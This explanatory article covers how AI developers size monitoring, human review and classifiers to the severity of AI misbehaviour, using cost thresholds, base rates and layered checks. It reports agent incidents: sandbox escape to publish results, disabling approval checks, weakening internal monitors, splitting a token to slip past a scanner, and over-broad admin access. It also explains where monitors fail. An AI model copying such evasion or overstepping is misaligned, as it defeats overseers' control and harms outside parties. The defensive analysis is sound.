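# Matching the Monitoring of AI to the Severity of the Threat

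## What is monitored, and what makes one kind of AI misbehavior more serious than another?

AI monitoring means examining what AI systems do, in training and in use, to find and stop harmful activity. Companies that build large models monitor the public's conversations with chatbots, the work of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by running commands and operating software), and the training runs of new models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) has separate sections on monitoring during training and monitoring models used inside the company. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, a detection system can draw on users' requests, the model's responses, its written reasoning, or its activations (the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer).

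A large AI company handles millions of sessions a day. Nearly all are harmless, and the company has few people to look for the rest. Even a single incident can produce more text than a team can read. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the independent evaluator METR had about 1,300 transcripts to examine and spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of the evidence, as Hall and Thompson recount in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026). Having a person approve each command works for short tasks, but Vorwerck notes in *Running auto mode in production* (2026) that the person becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

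Companies therefore use monitors to ration human attention. A monitor is a program, an AI model or a person that examines what an AI system does and flags activity that looks harmful. A flag sent to people is an alert. A false positive is a flag on harmless activity, and a miss, or false negative, is harmful activity that the monitor does not flag. Setting a monitor to flag more activity usually reduces misses but adds false positives. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both error rates for a monitor that checks the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It also missed 17% of a very small sample of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized.

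At those rates, the share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate, which is the share of all activity that is harmful. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a million actions contain 100 harmful ones. A monitor with Anthropic's error rates would catch 83 of them and also flag about 4,000 harmless actions, so only one flag in fifty would be correct. If one action in 100 were harmful, two in three of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

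Base rates of AI misbehavior are hard to measure and differ between settings. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used an AI judge to grade 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organization Transluce. One of the behaviors graded was "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens checks on its work without the user's permission. Severe cases appeared in 1.9% of sessions from a public dataset and in none of the 3,671 sessions from Transluce's own staff. These rates also depend on the definition of "severe". Zhang classed misbehavior as severe if it was flagrant (blatant and persistent, or with signs of malicious intent) or had significant consequences, so a session could count as severe without any damage.

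### Misuse and misalignment

Harm can start with a person or with the AI system. Misuse is a person using an AI system to do harm, for example by asking a chatbot for help with a weapon. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing ends, or using means, that its developers and users did not intend. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the same detection methods can serve against both. But the evidence tends to be in different places. The user's requests can reveal a good deal about misuse, while in a case of misalignment the request may be innocent and the problem may show only in the system's actions or reasoning.

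Anthropic further divides the causes of dangerous agent actions into four types. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but takes steps the user would not approve, such as using a password it found. An agent can also make an honest mistake about how far a command's effects will reach. In a prompt injection, an attacker takes control of someone else's agent by planting instructions in a web page or file, a form of misuse in which the user is a victim. Finally, a model may pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this last case in practice at the time, and it tuned its monitor mainly to overeagerness and mistakes.

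The cause makes no difference when the company is blocking a single command, but it matters more for what the company should expect next. An agent that mistook one machine for another will probably stop when corrected. An attacker will look for another way in, and a model with a hidden aim might too.

### A ladder of severity

A useful scale for AI misbehavior has four levels of severity: nuisance, contained breach, serious harm to outsiders, and catastrophe.

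A nuisance is typically an agent exceeding its instructions to finish a task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model used inside the company that launched a second coding agent with the approval checks switched off to reach a command-line tool. The tool would have worked with the checks on. OpenAI judged the incident low-severity.

The same model also committed a breach of rules that was imperfectly contained. OpenAI had it attempt the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the contest's own instructions, which tell entrants to submit on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox, a closed environment for running code, was supposed to prevent this, but the model spent an hour finding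 a weakness in it and then published its result. The submission revealed a technique for training small models. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other contestants had already seen the technique, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

The Hugging Face break-in belongs on the step for serious harm to outsiders, because the agents attacked another company's live systems. A criminal's use of a chatbot to shut down a hospital's network would belong on the same step, as a case of misuse. Some cases fall between steps. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes a German wiki that OpenAI's agents filled with their own material. The incident plainly affected outsiders, but it was not clearly a security breach or serious harm, for which the European Union's code of practice sets reporting deadlines.

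The most serious category is catastrophe, which includes sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later disaster. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, considered whether Anthropic's models might take misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk, as of summer 2025, to be very low but not fully negligible. Such acts are hard to grade because their immediate effects can be small. For example, a model that helps with safety research might alter a test so that a dangerous successor will pass it. The immediate damage would be a few changed lines of code, so a monitor that ranked activity by visible damage would class it as a nuisance. The act is grave because it makes something much worse more likely, perhaps years later.

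### What places a case on the ladder

The most obvious factor is the size of the harm, though companies measure it on very different scales. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades coding sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database (one that a live service depends on) scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. For nearly any company, a 10 on Anthropic's scale would still fall far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

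Scores on Anthropic's scale also depend on whether the harm can be undone. The scratch file scores 0 because the user can undo the change, and a score of 10 is for harm that nobody can undo. Publication is hard to reverse even when the material is minor, as the speedrun case showed.

Misbehavior is more serious when it can do harm faster than people can respond. Anthropic reports that one of its agents tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small units of a computing cluster) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. Such harm can be done within minutes. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces a concern, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Such an alert might have reached someone during the hour the speedrun model spent probing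 its sandbox, but it would come too late to stop a mass deletion. Anthropic's monitor stopped the deletions only because it checks commands before they run.

The same situation can lead to different outcomes depending on the system's abilities. Earlier OpenAI models also failed to get their speedrun results past the sandbox, and OpenAI reports that they gave up on that part of the task. The newer model was more persistent, and the sandbox was no longer an adequate obstacle.

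An AI's access to tools and sensitive assets limits how much damage it can do. In another incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. The monitor blocked the change. Otherwise, any later mistake or attack involving that role could have affected everything in the account.

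The same command can be harmless or serious depending on what the agent can access. An agent that deletes every row of a practice database in a sandbox does no lasting harm, since the user can create another copy. Running that command on a production database could erase customers' records. Agents can also mistake one setting for the other, and Anthropic's example of an honest mistake is an agent that takes a shared resource for a test one. Uploading code to a team's private store is routine, but uploading it to a public one is a leak, so Anthropic's monitor checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the command runs. This kind of context seems to help. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the monitor with synthetic examples of dangerous behavior, Anthropic responded mainly by giving the monitor more information about its surroundings, and its miss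 rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

The severity of an act also depends on whether it is graded by what it did or by what it could have done. In one incident that OpenAI judged low-severity, a model whose commands kept hanging tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on the pod, but the command timed out. Graded by its outcome, the act was harmless, but its potential severity depends on what else was running on the pod.

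### Models, workloads and events

Companies group AI models, workloads and incidents into severity tiers based on how much harm each could do. Each tier has a set level of scrutiny.

A model's tier depends on its abilities. Since August 2026, OpenAI has required that any model at least as capable as its Sol model be monitored during all reinforcement learning (training in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success) and all evaluations that involve tools. Frontier safety policies, the published rules that link a model's dangerous abilities to safeguards, similarly use capability thresholds.

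A workload is a job that an AI system is doing, and its tier depends mainly on what the job gives the system access to. OpenAI applies its strictest security controls to all cyber-related work, whichever model does it, and to work involving Astra, a model with possibly critical hacking ability. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) grade uses of AI by risk and match each grade to a form of human involvement. In high-risk and medium-risk uses, a person takes part in decisions as the system makes them ("human in the loop"). In low-risk uses, a person supervises and steps in when needed ("human on the loop"). They also describe a "human in command", who keeps final authority over the system.

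An event's tier depends on what the monitor flagged. At OpenAI, a likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers a highest-priority alert. The company also grades incidents after the fact, and its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how it tracks, investigates and discloses them. These grades are open to dispute. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that agents weakened the system during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not deem the incidents its most severe. Weakening a monitor may do no direct damage, but it can hide later misbehavior.

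A company can assign tiers to models and workloads before anything goes wrong. It can grade an event only after someone or something notices it, so event tiers depend on the monitoring that the other tiers provide. A company can also combine the two approaches. In an example from Kandikatla and Radeljić, an AI system processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials by itself, as a low-risk workload, but passes a report to a person when the seriousness of the side effect is in doubt.

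### Four ways to intensify monitoring

A company can monitor an activity more closely by increasing coverage, depth, speed or its power to stop the activity. It can change any of these without the others.

Coverage is the share of activity that a monitor examines. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on frontier training runs and internal use of its best models, and did not monitor every training run with tools. It widened the monitoring requirement in the summer of 2026. After concluding on August 7 that Astra might have critical hacking ability, it extended monitoring to everything Astra does with tools.

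Depth is how thorough the monitoring is. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a sequence of probes (simple detectors that read a model's activations), an AI reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and, finally, a human response. Depth also means examining whole sequences of actions. In one case OpenAI describes, a scanner blocked a model from using an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran, so the complete token never appeared in one piece. A monitor that checked the steps separately could have approved every step.

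Monitoring can finish checking an action before it takes effect, raise an alert within minutes or hours, or review stored logs long afterward. The Frontier Model Forum considers these later reviews cheap and useful for finding patterns that live monitors miss, but they cannot prevent the harm they uncover.

Responses to a flag range from a warning to a complete halt. When a Claude Code agent delegates a task to another agent and the monitor flags the returned work, Anthropic's system only attaches a warning. When the monitor flags a dangerous command, the system blocks it and lets the agent try something safer. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and refers the matter to the user. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that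 the flag is a false positive.

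## How much monitoring does each level of harm justify?

When a flag is wrong, any response to it wastes time. A reviewer checks a harmless session, or researchers wait while a team examines a job it has paused. A company can decide how much scrutiny a case deserves by comparing this wasted time with the harm that acting on the flag might prevent.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, L the loss that the company averts by acting on a harmful case, and c the cost of a false alarm. If the company acts, it has a chance p of averting L and a chance 1 − p of wasting c. Acting pays when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, which is the same as

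p > c/(c + L).

If c is $50, the threshold for a $500 harm is 50/550, or about 9%. For a $1 billion harm, it is about 0.000005%, or one chance in 20 million.

The formula comes from medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) attributes it to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. They set the threshold at 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with L and H with c gives c/(c + L). Pauker and Kassirer assumed that the doctor had no further test to order, but a company monitoring AI can usually run another check before deciding whether to act on a flag.

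A false alarm can also do more harm when the stakes are higher. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of its value, while approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. But the threshold never falls below about 2%, however large the payment, because the bank also loses more income by refusing a larger legitimate payment.

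A company can reasonably investigate a suspicion of AI misbehavior that is much too weak to justify a drastic response, because drastic responses cost more when the suspicion is wrong. If reading a transcript costs $50 and wrongly halting a training run costs $1 million, a one in 20 million chance of a $1 billion harm justifies reading the transcript, but halting the run requires a chance of about one in 1,000.

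L is usually smaller than the total harm because acting does not always succeed. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether and how to deploy AI systems, breaks success into detecting a failure, intervening in time and containing it. Even a perfect detector averts no harm if nobody intervenes in time. In an invented example, a monitor detects 70–90% of failures, people intervene in time in 60–80% of those, and they contain 60–80% of the failures they reach. Overall, they contain only 25–58% of failures.

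A monitor's score may also need correcting before it can be used as p. Suppose developers train a monitor on examples of which half are harmful, and it gives a session a 95% chance of being harmful. Elkan proved a formula for correcting such an estimate when the base rate changes. If only one real session in 10,000 is harmful, the corrected probability is about 0.2%. At that probability, a $50 review is easily justified for a $1 billion harm but not for a $500 one.

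### What base rates do to a good monitor

Suppose a monitor examines a million sessions, catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If one session in 200 is a nuisance, the monitor catches 4,750 of the 5,000 nuisances. It also flags 9,950 harmless sessions, so about a third of its flags are correct. That is well above the 9% threshold, and each flag is worth a $50 review if a nuisance does $500 of damage.

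If the monitor is instead used to detect something grave that occurs in one session in a million, it still raises about 10,000 false flags for each true case. Only about one flag in 10,500 is correct. Improving detection from 95% to 100% would leave all 10,000 false flags, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would remove 9,000 of them.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, found the same problem in software that detects intrusions into computer systems. Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them from two attempted intrusions. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson doubted that designers could reach that rate while catching at least half of the intrusions. Anthropic's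 monitor for Claude Code has a false positive rate 400 times as high as that.

Acting on a monitor's alarms may not be worthwhile even if the monitor detects failures well. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for AI-controlled robots and measured both the accuracy of the alarms and the cost of intervening. Across 15 combinations of monitor and setting, the monitors passed 61 of 75 tests of detection and timing, but the evidence did not show a lower cost than never intervening for any of the 15. When the researchers weakened the robots' controlling models so that they failed more often, one monitor beat never intervening in three of six tests. The largest gain came in a setting where the robots failed 34% of the time.

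### Adding a second check

A company can cut false alerts by running a second check on flagged sessions. Suppose the second check catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Only about 10 of the 10,000 false flags then reach a person. But both checks must catch a harmful session, so overall detection falls from 95% to 85.5% (95% × 90%). The share of harmful sessions that escape nearly triples, from 5% to 14.5%.

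This trade can still be worthwhile when few people are available to review flags. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50, after AI systems filter and summarize the flags. Without a filter, a team that read 50 of the 10,001 flags at random would have about a 0.5% chance of finding the one grave session. With the second check, the team could read every remaining alert and would have an 85.5% chance.

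These figures assume that the two checks err independently, so the second is no more likely to be wrong about a session the first got wrong than about any other. If the checks tend to err on the same sessions, the figures would rise or fall depending on whether both checks must flag a session or one is enough.

| Result for a million sessions | Independent errors | Errors on the same sessions |
|---|---|---|
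| Both must flag: share of harmful sessions caught | 85.5% | 90% |
| Both must flag: false alerts | 10 | 1,000 |
| Either may flag: share of harmful sessions caught | 99.5% | 95% |
| Either may flag: false alerts | 10,990 | 10,000 |

When both checks must flag a session, shared misses do not reduce detection. The second check loses fewer new cases if it misses those the first has already missed, so detection stays between 85% and 90% however the misses overlap. Shared false positives are the bigger problem, because they can raise the number of false alerts from 10 to 1,000. When a flag from either check is enough, shared misses can raise the share of harmful sessions that escape from 0.5% to 5%. Srivastava recommends working with these upper and lower limits unless someone has shown that the checks fail independently.

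AI monitors probably share many errors. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they carry about as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, including models from different providers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Buying the second check from another company therefore helps less than one might hope, and *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) found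 that judges of agent actions share errors across vendors. Fixed rules differ more from an AI monitor than a second AI monitor does, but the rule layer in that research had a miss rate of 52.9% on one set of test actions.

A company can avoid assuming that two checks make independent errors by testing the second on sessions that the first has flagged. If one check flags a harmless session, another is likely to flag it too, so a 0.1% false positive rate on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to the rate on flagged sessions.

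### When the loss is extreme

By the break-even formula, the second check isn't worth using for grave harms. It saves the company about 9,990 reviews, which would cost about $500,000 at $50 each. But it also lowers the chance of catching a $1 billion harm from 95% to 85.5%, which adds $95 million to the expected loss. On this basis, people should read all 10,000 flags.

They should also read the sessions that the monitor does not flag. Because the monitor misses 5% of grave sessions, each of these 990,000 sessions still has about one chance in 19.8 million of being grave, just above the threshold of one in 20 million. Reviewing all million sessions at ten minutes each would take about 20,000 people a full working day. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people at Anthropic review about 0.0001% of AI agents' activity or less.

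Computing power also runs short when reviews are thorough. METR's AI analysis of the Hugging Face break-in cost about $300 per transcript. At that price, examining a million sessions would cost $300 million.

The formula can require almost total review even at much less extreme stakes. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) tested an AI guard on 125 agent actions, most of them chosen to be difficult. Turan treated letting the most dangerous actions run as 50 times worse than a false alarm. The best policy under that weighting was to send almost every action to a person. But in a simulation where reviewers became less reliable after 25 reviews, sending every action let 57% of dangerous actions through, compared with 42% when the guard sent only 64% of actions. This result depends on the fatigue Turan assumed and would need testing on real reviewers.

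Doctors do not seem to follow the formula strictly either. *Rational decision making in medicine* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale, 2017) cites an estimate that treating tuberculosis does 36 times as much good for a sick patient as it does harm to a healthy one. Under the formula, doctors should therefore treat anyone with more than a 2.7% chance of having the disease, so most of the people treated near that threshold would be healthy. In practice, doctors' thresholds were between 20% and 60%. The paper attributes the gap to regret, which the formula leaves out, and argues that following the formula strictly makes overtreatment a built-in part of medicine. In the $1 billion example, the ratio of benefit to harm is 20 million, so the formula would favor excess far more strongly.

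### Dividing a fixed budget

When reviewers' time is limited, the company has to decide which cases most deserve it. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, set a limit on the false positive rate and look for the monitor that detects the most misuse within it. They capped the rate at 10% in their tests. On a million sessions, that would allow about 100,000 false flags, so a company that can review only 50 would need a cap of about 0.005%.

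The company can rank cases by the expected loss averted per hour of review, which is pL divided by the hours the review takes. Reviewers then work down the list until their time runs out. No other way of spending the budget averts more expected harm, because moving time from a case reviewers have read to one they haven't would avert no more harm per hour.

In the example of a million sessions, suppose that every review takes the same time. The team should start with the 11 or so alerts that pass both checks, each worth about $79 million in expected loss averted. Next are the nearly 10,000 flags that the second check dismissed, at about $9,500 each. The nuisance flags come last, at about $160 each, and a team with time for 500 reviews would never reach them. The order of the last two groups depends on how often grave sessions occur, which nobody has measured. If they occur once in 100 million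 sessions rather than once in a million, the dismissed flags are worth only about $95 each and should come after the nuisance flags, which changes how the team should spend nearly all of its time.

A company can guard against such errors by reserving some reviewing time for each severity tier. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by tier and period. It also suggests adding known bad outputs to the queue to measure whether reviewers catch them.

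Some human review may be justified even for low-stakes work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the share of an agent's actions that people should review. If errors do not spread, people should review every action when the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and none otherwise. If unreviewed errors lead to further errors, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even when the expected harm is less than the review cost. People should review about a fifth of actions when the expected harm is a third of the review cost, almost all when it is four-fifths, and all when it exceeds the cost. The exact shares depend on how fast errors spread, which a company would have to estimate.

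The same reasoning applies to computing. In *StepShield* (2026), rules that cost nothing to run settled 74.2% of agent steps, and an AI judge handled the rest. Such systems usually call a larger AI model when the first monitor is unsure. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* that this wastes calls, because the larger model may do no better on those cases. In one of their examples, a chatbot explained how to damage someone's car. The first monitor, a probe, was confident that the exchange was low-stakes, so a rule based on uncertainty never called the larger model, which would have corrected the mistake. In another, the probe was right about a report on a wrist scan, but the rule called the larger model, which got it wrong.

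Pona and colleagues trained a second probe to predict how much the larger model would improve each answer, and set a threshold on that prediction to keep calls within a budget. With calls allowed on 35% of cases, their method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the rule based on uncertainty. When they allowed calls on 80% of cases but used an expert that was usually worse than the probe, the method consulted it on only about 35%. However, half of the test examples were high-stakes, so the results do not show how well the method would find one harmful session in a million.

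### Tiers set by rules

A company can also set the level of monitoring without estimating probabilities at all. Srivastava's R-BED proposal, published in November 2026, does this with five ordinal judgments, which use ranked labels instead of measured quantities. An assessor considers each way in which a system could cause harm and judges:

- how serious the consequences would be, from class 1 (low) to class 4 (severe)
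- how widely the harm could occur, from 1 (narrow) to 4 (broad)
- how well tests have shown the safeguards to work
- whether the evidence is current, stale or unresolved
- how good detection is, and whether it might come after the harm begins

The assessor then goes through six rules in order, and the first that fits decides the tier. Each tier has default intervals for checks.

| Tier | Cases it covers | Automated check | Human review | Retest of safeguards | Longest authorization |
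|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Class 3 or 4 with weak safeguards, doubtful evidence or possibly late detection | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | 90 days |
| T2 | Other class 3 or 4 cases and irreversible harm; class 2 with broad exposure and weak safeguards or evidence | Daily | Monthly | Quarterly | 180 days |
| T3 | Other class 2 cases; class 1 with broad exposure and weak safeguards | Weekly | Quarterly | Twice a year | 365 days |
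| T4 | Everything else | Monthly | Yearly | Yearly | 365 days |

Suppose an agent could delete a live customer database, and the assessor puts that harm in class 3. If the company would learn of the deletion only from the next day's logs, the case belongs in T1. If current test evidence shows that a monitor blocks such commands before they run, the case moves to T2. The harm stays in class 3 because Srivastava grades it as if no safeguard existed. A company therefore cannot cite its safeguards to call the harm minor.

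When the tiers require more work than the company can do, it funds the highest tier first. Within a tier, it ranks cases by consequence class and then by exposure. Unfunded cases go on a list for the company's governance committee so that no one can quietly move them to a lower tier. The company also reserves part of the budget for random audits across all tiers. If nobody has monitored a route to harm, Srivastava treats its safety as unresolved, even if no one has found a problem.

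Srivastava offers the intervals as illustrations for each company to adjust, and they are not based on data. Nobody has tested whether these tiers avoid more harm than dividing the same budget evenly or by how often problems occur. Srivastava expects the tiers to do better only where the severity of problems doesn't match their frequency and assessors classify consequences reliably. In some other settings, Srivastava expects them to do no better, or even worse.

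### Choosing when the probabilities are guesses

Rough numbers are often enough for common harms. If a third of nuisance flags are right and a false alarm costs $50, reviewing the flags pays whether a nuisance does $500 or $5,000 of damage, because only about 9% of flags need to be right in the first case and 1% in the second. The company can also measure the base rate by sampling a few thousand sessions. If it writes its guesses down, anyone can change one and see whether the decision changes.

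For grave harms, the probabilities that matter are too small to measure. By Srivastava's arithmetic, a tester needs 2,995 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in 20 million would take about 60 million trials, all independent and correctly graded. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose to keep estimating risk as a system runs. They define risk as expected harm, give the system's data, hardware and models separate risk budgets, and update the estimates when the system behaves unexpectedly. But their method starts from ratings of the components, not from direct observation of the harm or its probability, so its estimate for a catastrophe that has never happened would depend heavily on those ratings.

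Rules can do better than calculation when information is poor. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale cite a simple decision tree that outperformed a 50-variable statistical model in deciding which patients with chest pain to send to a coronary care unit. R-BED's rules can also increase scrutiny when evidence is stale or missing, by moving a serious harm into the top tier. In an expected-loss calculation, someone who knows little can justify not monitoring by entering a very small probability of harm.

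The labels are guesses too, though, and they can change the outcome. Moving a narrow risk with weak safeguards from class 3 to class 2 reduces human review from weekly to quarterly. Assessors may well disagree about such labels. When Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, one labeled 87 of the 125 actions safe and another only 45. The tiers are also coarse, since two class 4 risks can receive the same weekly review even if one is a thousand times more likely than the other.

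A company could combine the two methods. It could use tiers to guarantee a minimum of scrutiny for grave harms, even if it guesses that their probability is low, and rank the cases within each tier by expected loss. Random audits would help both methods, because they can find harmful sessions that no monitor flagged and so improve estimates of how often the more common harms occur.

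## What does screening all use of a model cost, and how far can layered filters cut it?

A company usually needs at least one monitor that examines everything, whether it sets its severity tiers by rules or by expected loss. This screening burdens all users, nearly all of whom mean no harm. The most visible drawback is the refusal of harmless requests. Screening also takes computing power, which makes the model more expensive to run, and it can delay answers, especially if the company withholds each one until a monitor has checked all of it.

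Users also lose some privacy. Anthropic keeps data from Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, for 30 days and sometimes longer, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Anthropic says it does this to catch new attacks and abuse spread over several requests, and to reduce false positives. A company that wants to refuse fewer requests may therefore have to store more conversations.

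Finally, users who are refused too often can switch to a model with weaker safeguards or none. If they run that model on their own computers, the company can no longer monitor them.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic has published figures for how much computing and how many refusals two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers add. A classifier is a program that sorts content into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. They worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a dangerous field. Someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon, so a jailbreak that worked on only one question would be much less useful.

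The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. For example, the rules allowed explanations of high-school chemistry but forbade help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model generated examples of both kinds to train two classifiers. One classifier read each user's request. The other read the answer as the model wrote it and estimated, after every token (a word or part of a word), whether the complete answer would be harmful. The system could therefore stop an answer partway through, and users didn't have to wait for a check of the whole text.

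The prototype was too strict for everyday use because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. But about 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break it, and none found a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports, however, that a bug bounty program found one universal jailbreak.

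To make the system practical, Sharma and colleagues added many more examples of harmless content to the rules, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. In tests of this version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 95% of attempts to obtain information about chemical weapons with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%, close to the 20% overhead of OpenAI's internal monitoring. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. The same increase would mean 3,800 more refusals a day on a service with a million daily conversations.

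The 0.38-point figure applies only to rules about chemical weapons. The improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74% when the researchers used it with the prototype's rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 0.38-point figure also depends on how many false positives the researchers chose to accept, because they looked for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives on public sets of conversations below fixed limits.

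### Reusing the model's own computation

A separate classifier has to process a conversation from the beginning, although the model it guards has already done so. In other work at Anthropic in 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tried to use the guarded model's computation twice. Their cheapest method was a linear probe. It takes the activations h that the model has already computed, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

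p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers also tried retraining only the model's last layer as a classifier, which shared all the earlier layers with the original model.

The researchers trained both kinds of detector, probes and a retrained layer, on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The better probes added almost no computing and performed about as well as a separate classifier that needs 2% as much computing as the model it guards. The retrained layer slightly outperformed a classifier that needs 25% as much. The researchers could give only illustrative figures for the computing their own methods need, because Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret.

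A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest separate classifier, because a few dangerous lines in a long document barely change the average. Using the peak of a moving average instead worked much better.

A probe can also decide which prompts a stronger classifier should read. The computing cost of this arrangement is

C = C₁ + fC₂,

where C₁ is the cost of the probe, C₂ is the cost of the stronger classifier, and f is the share of harmless prompts that the probe passes on. The formula leaves out harmful prompts because they are so rare. Suppose the probe costs 0.1% of the guarded model's computing and passes 5% of prompts to a classifier that costs as much as the model itself. The total is then 5.1%, compared with 100% if the classifier read everything. In tests, the best two-stage systems cost less than a tenth as much as using the strongest classifier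 alone, with little loss of accuracy.

But nobody had tried to attack these probes directly. The test prompts from human attackers were written to defeat other classifiers. A determined attacker might focus on the probe, because a prompt that the probe classifies as harmless never reaches the stronger classifier.

### The two-stage system of January 2026

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built a complete system around a probe and had people attack it. The system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and handles each exchange in up to four steps:

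1. While Claude writes its answer, the probe reads Claude's activations at every token. A moving average smooths the scores, so one odd token is unlikely to cause a flag.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues and no other check runs.
3. If the score passes the threshold, a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the request and the answer together. Some harmful answers look innocent without the request.
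4. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%. It refuses only if the combined score is too high.

The researchers ran the system on real traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, meaning it ran in the background without affecting users. The probe escalated about 55,000 of every million queries (5.5%), and the system as a whole marked about 500 (0.05%) for refusal.

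The first stage can tolerate many false positives because a flag from the probe leads only to another check, which takes a little computing and perhaps adds a short delay. Developers can therefore use a fairly weak detector and set its threshold low enough to miss very little. If the system had instead refused everything the probe flagged, about one query in 18 would have failed.

The probe also removed the largest remaining source of computation. An earlier two-stage version had used a small separate classifier for the first check. That classifier needed about a third as much computation as the second to check the same text, but it read all traffic while the second read only about 10%, so it accounted for about 77% of the system's computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared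 with about eight billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

Pairing a classifier with a probe may also work better than pairing it with another classifier. On attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores were less correlated with the larger classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, so the probe and the larger classifier probably share fewer errors.

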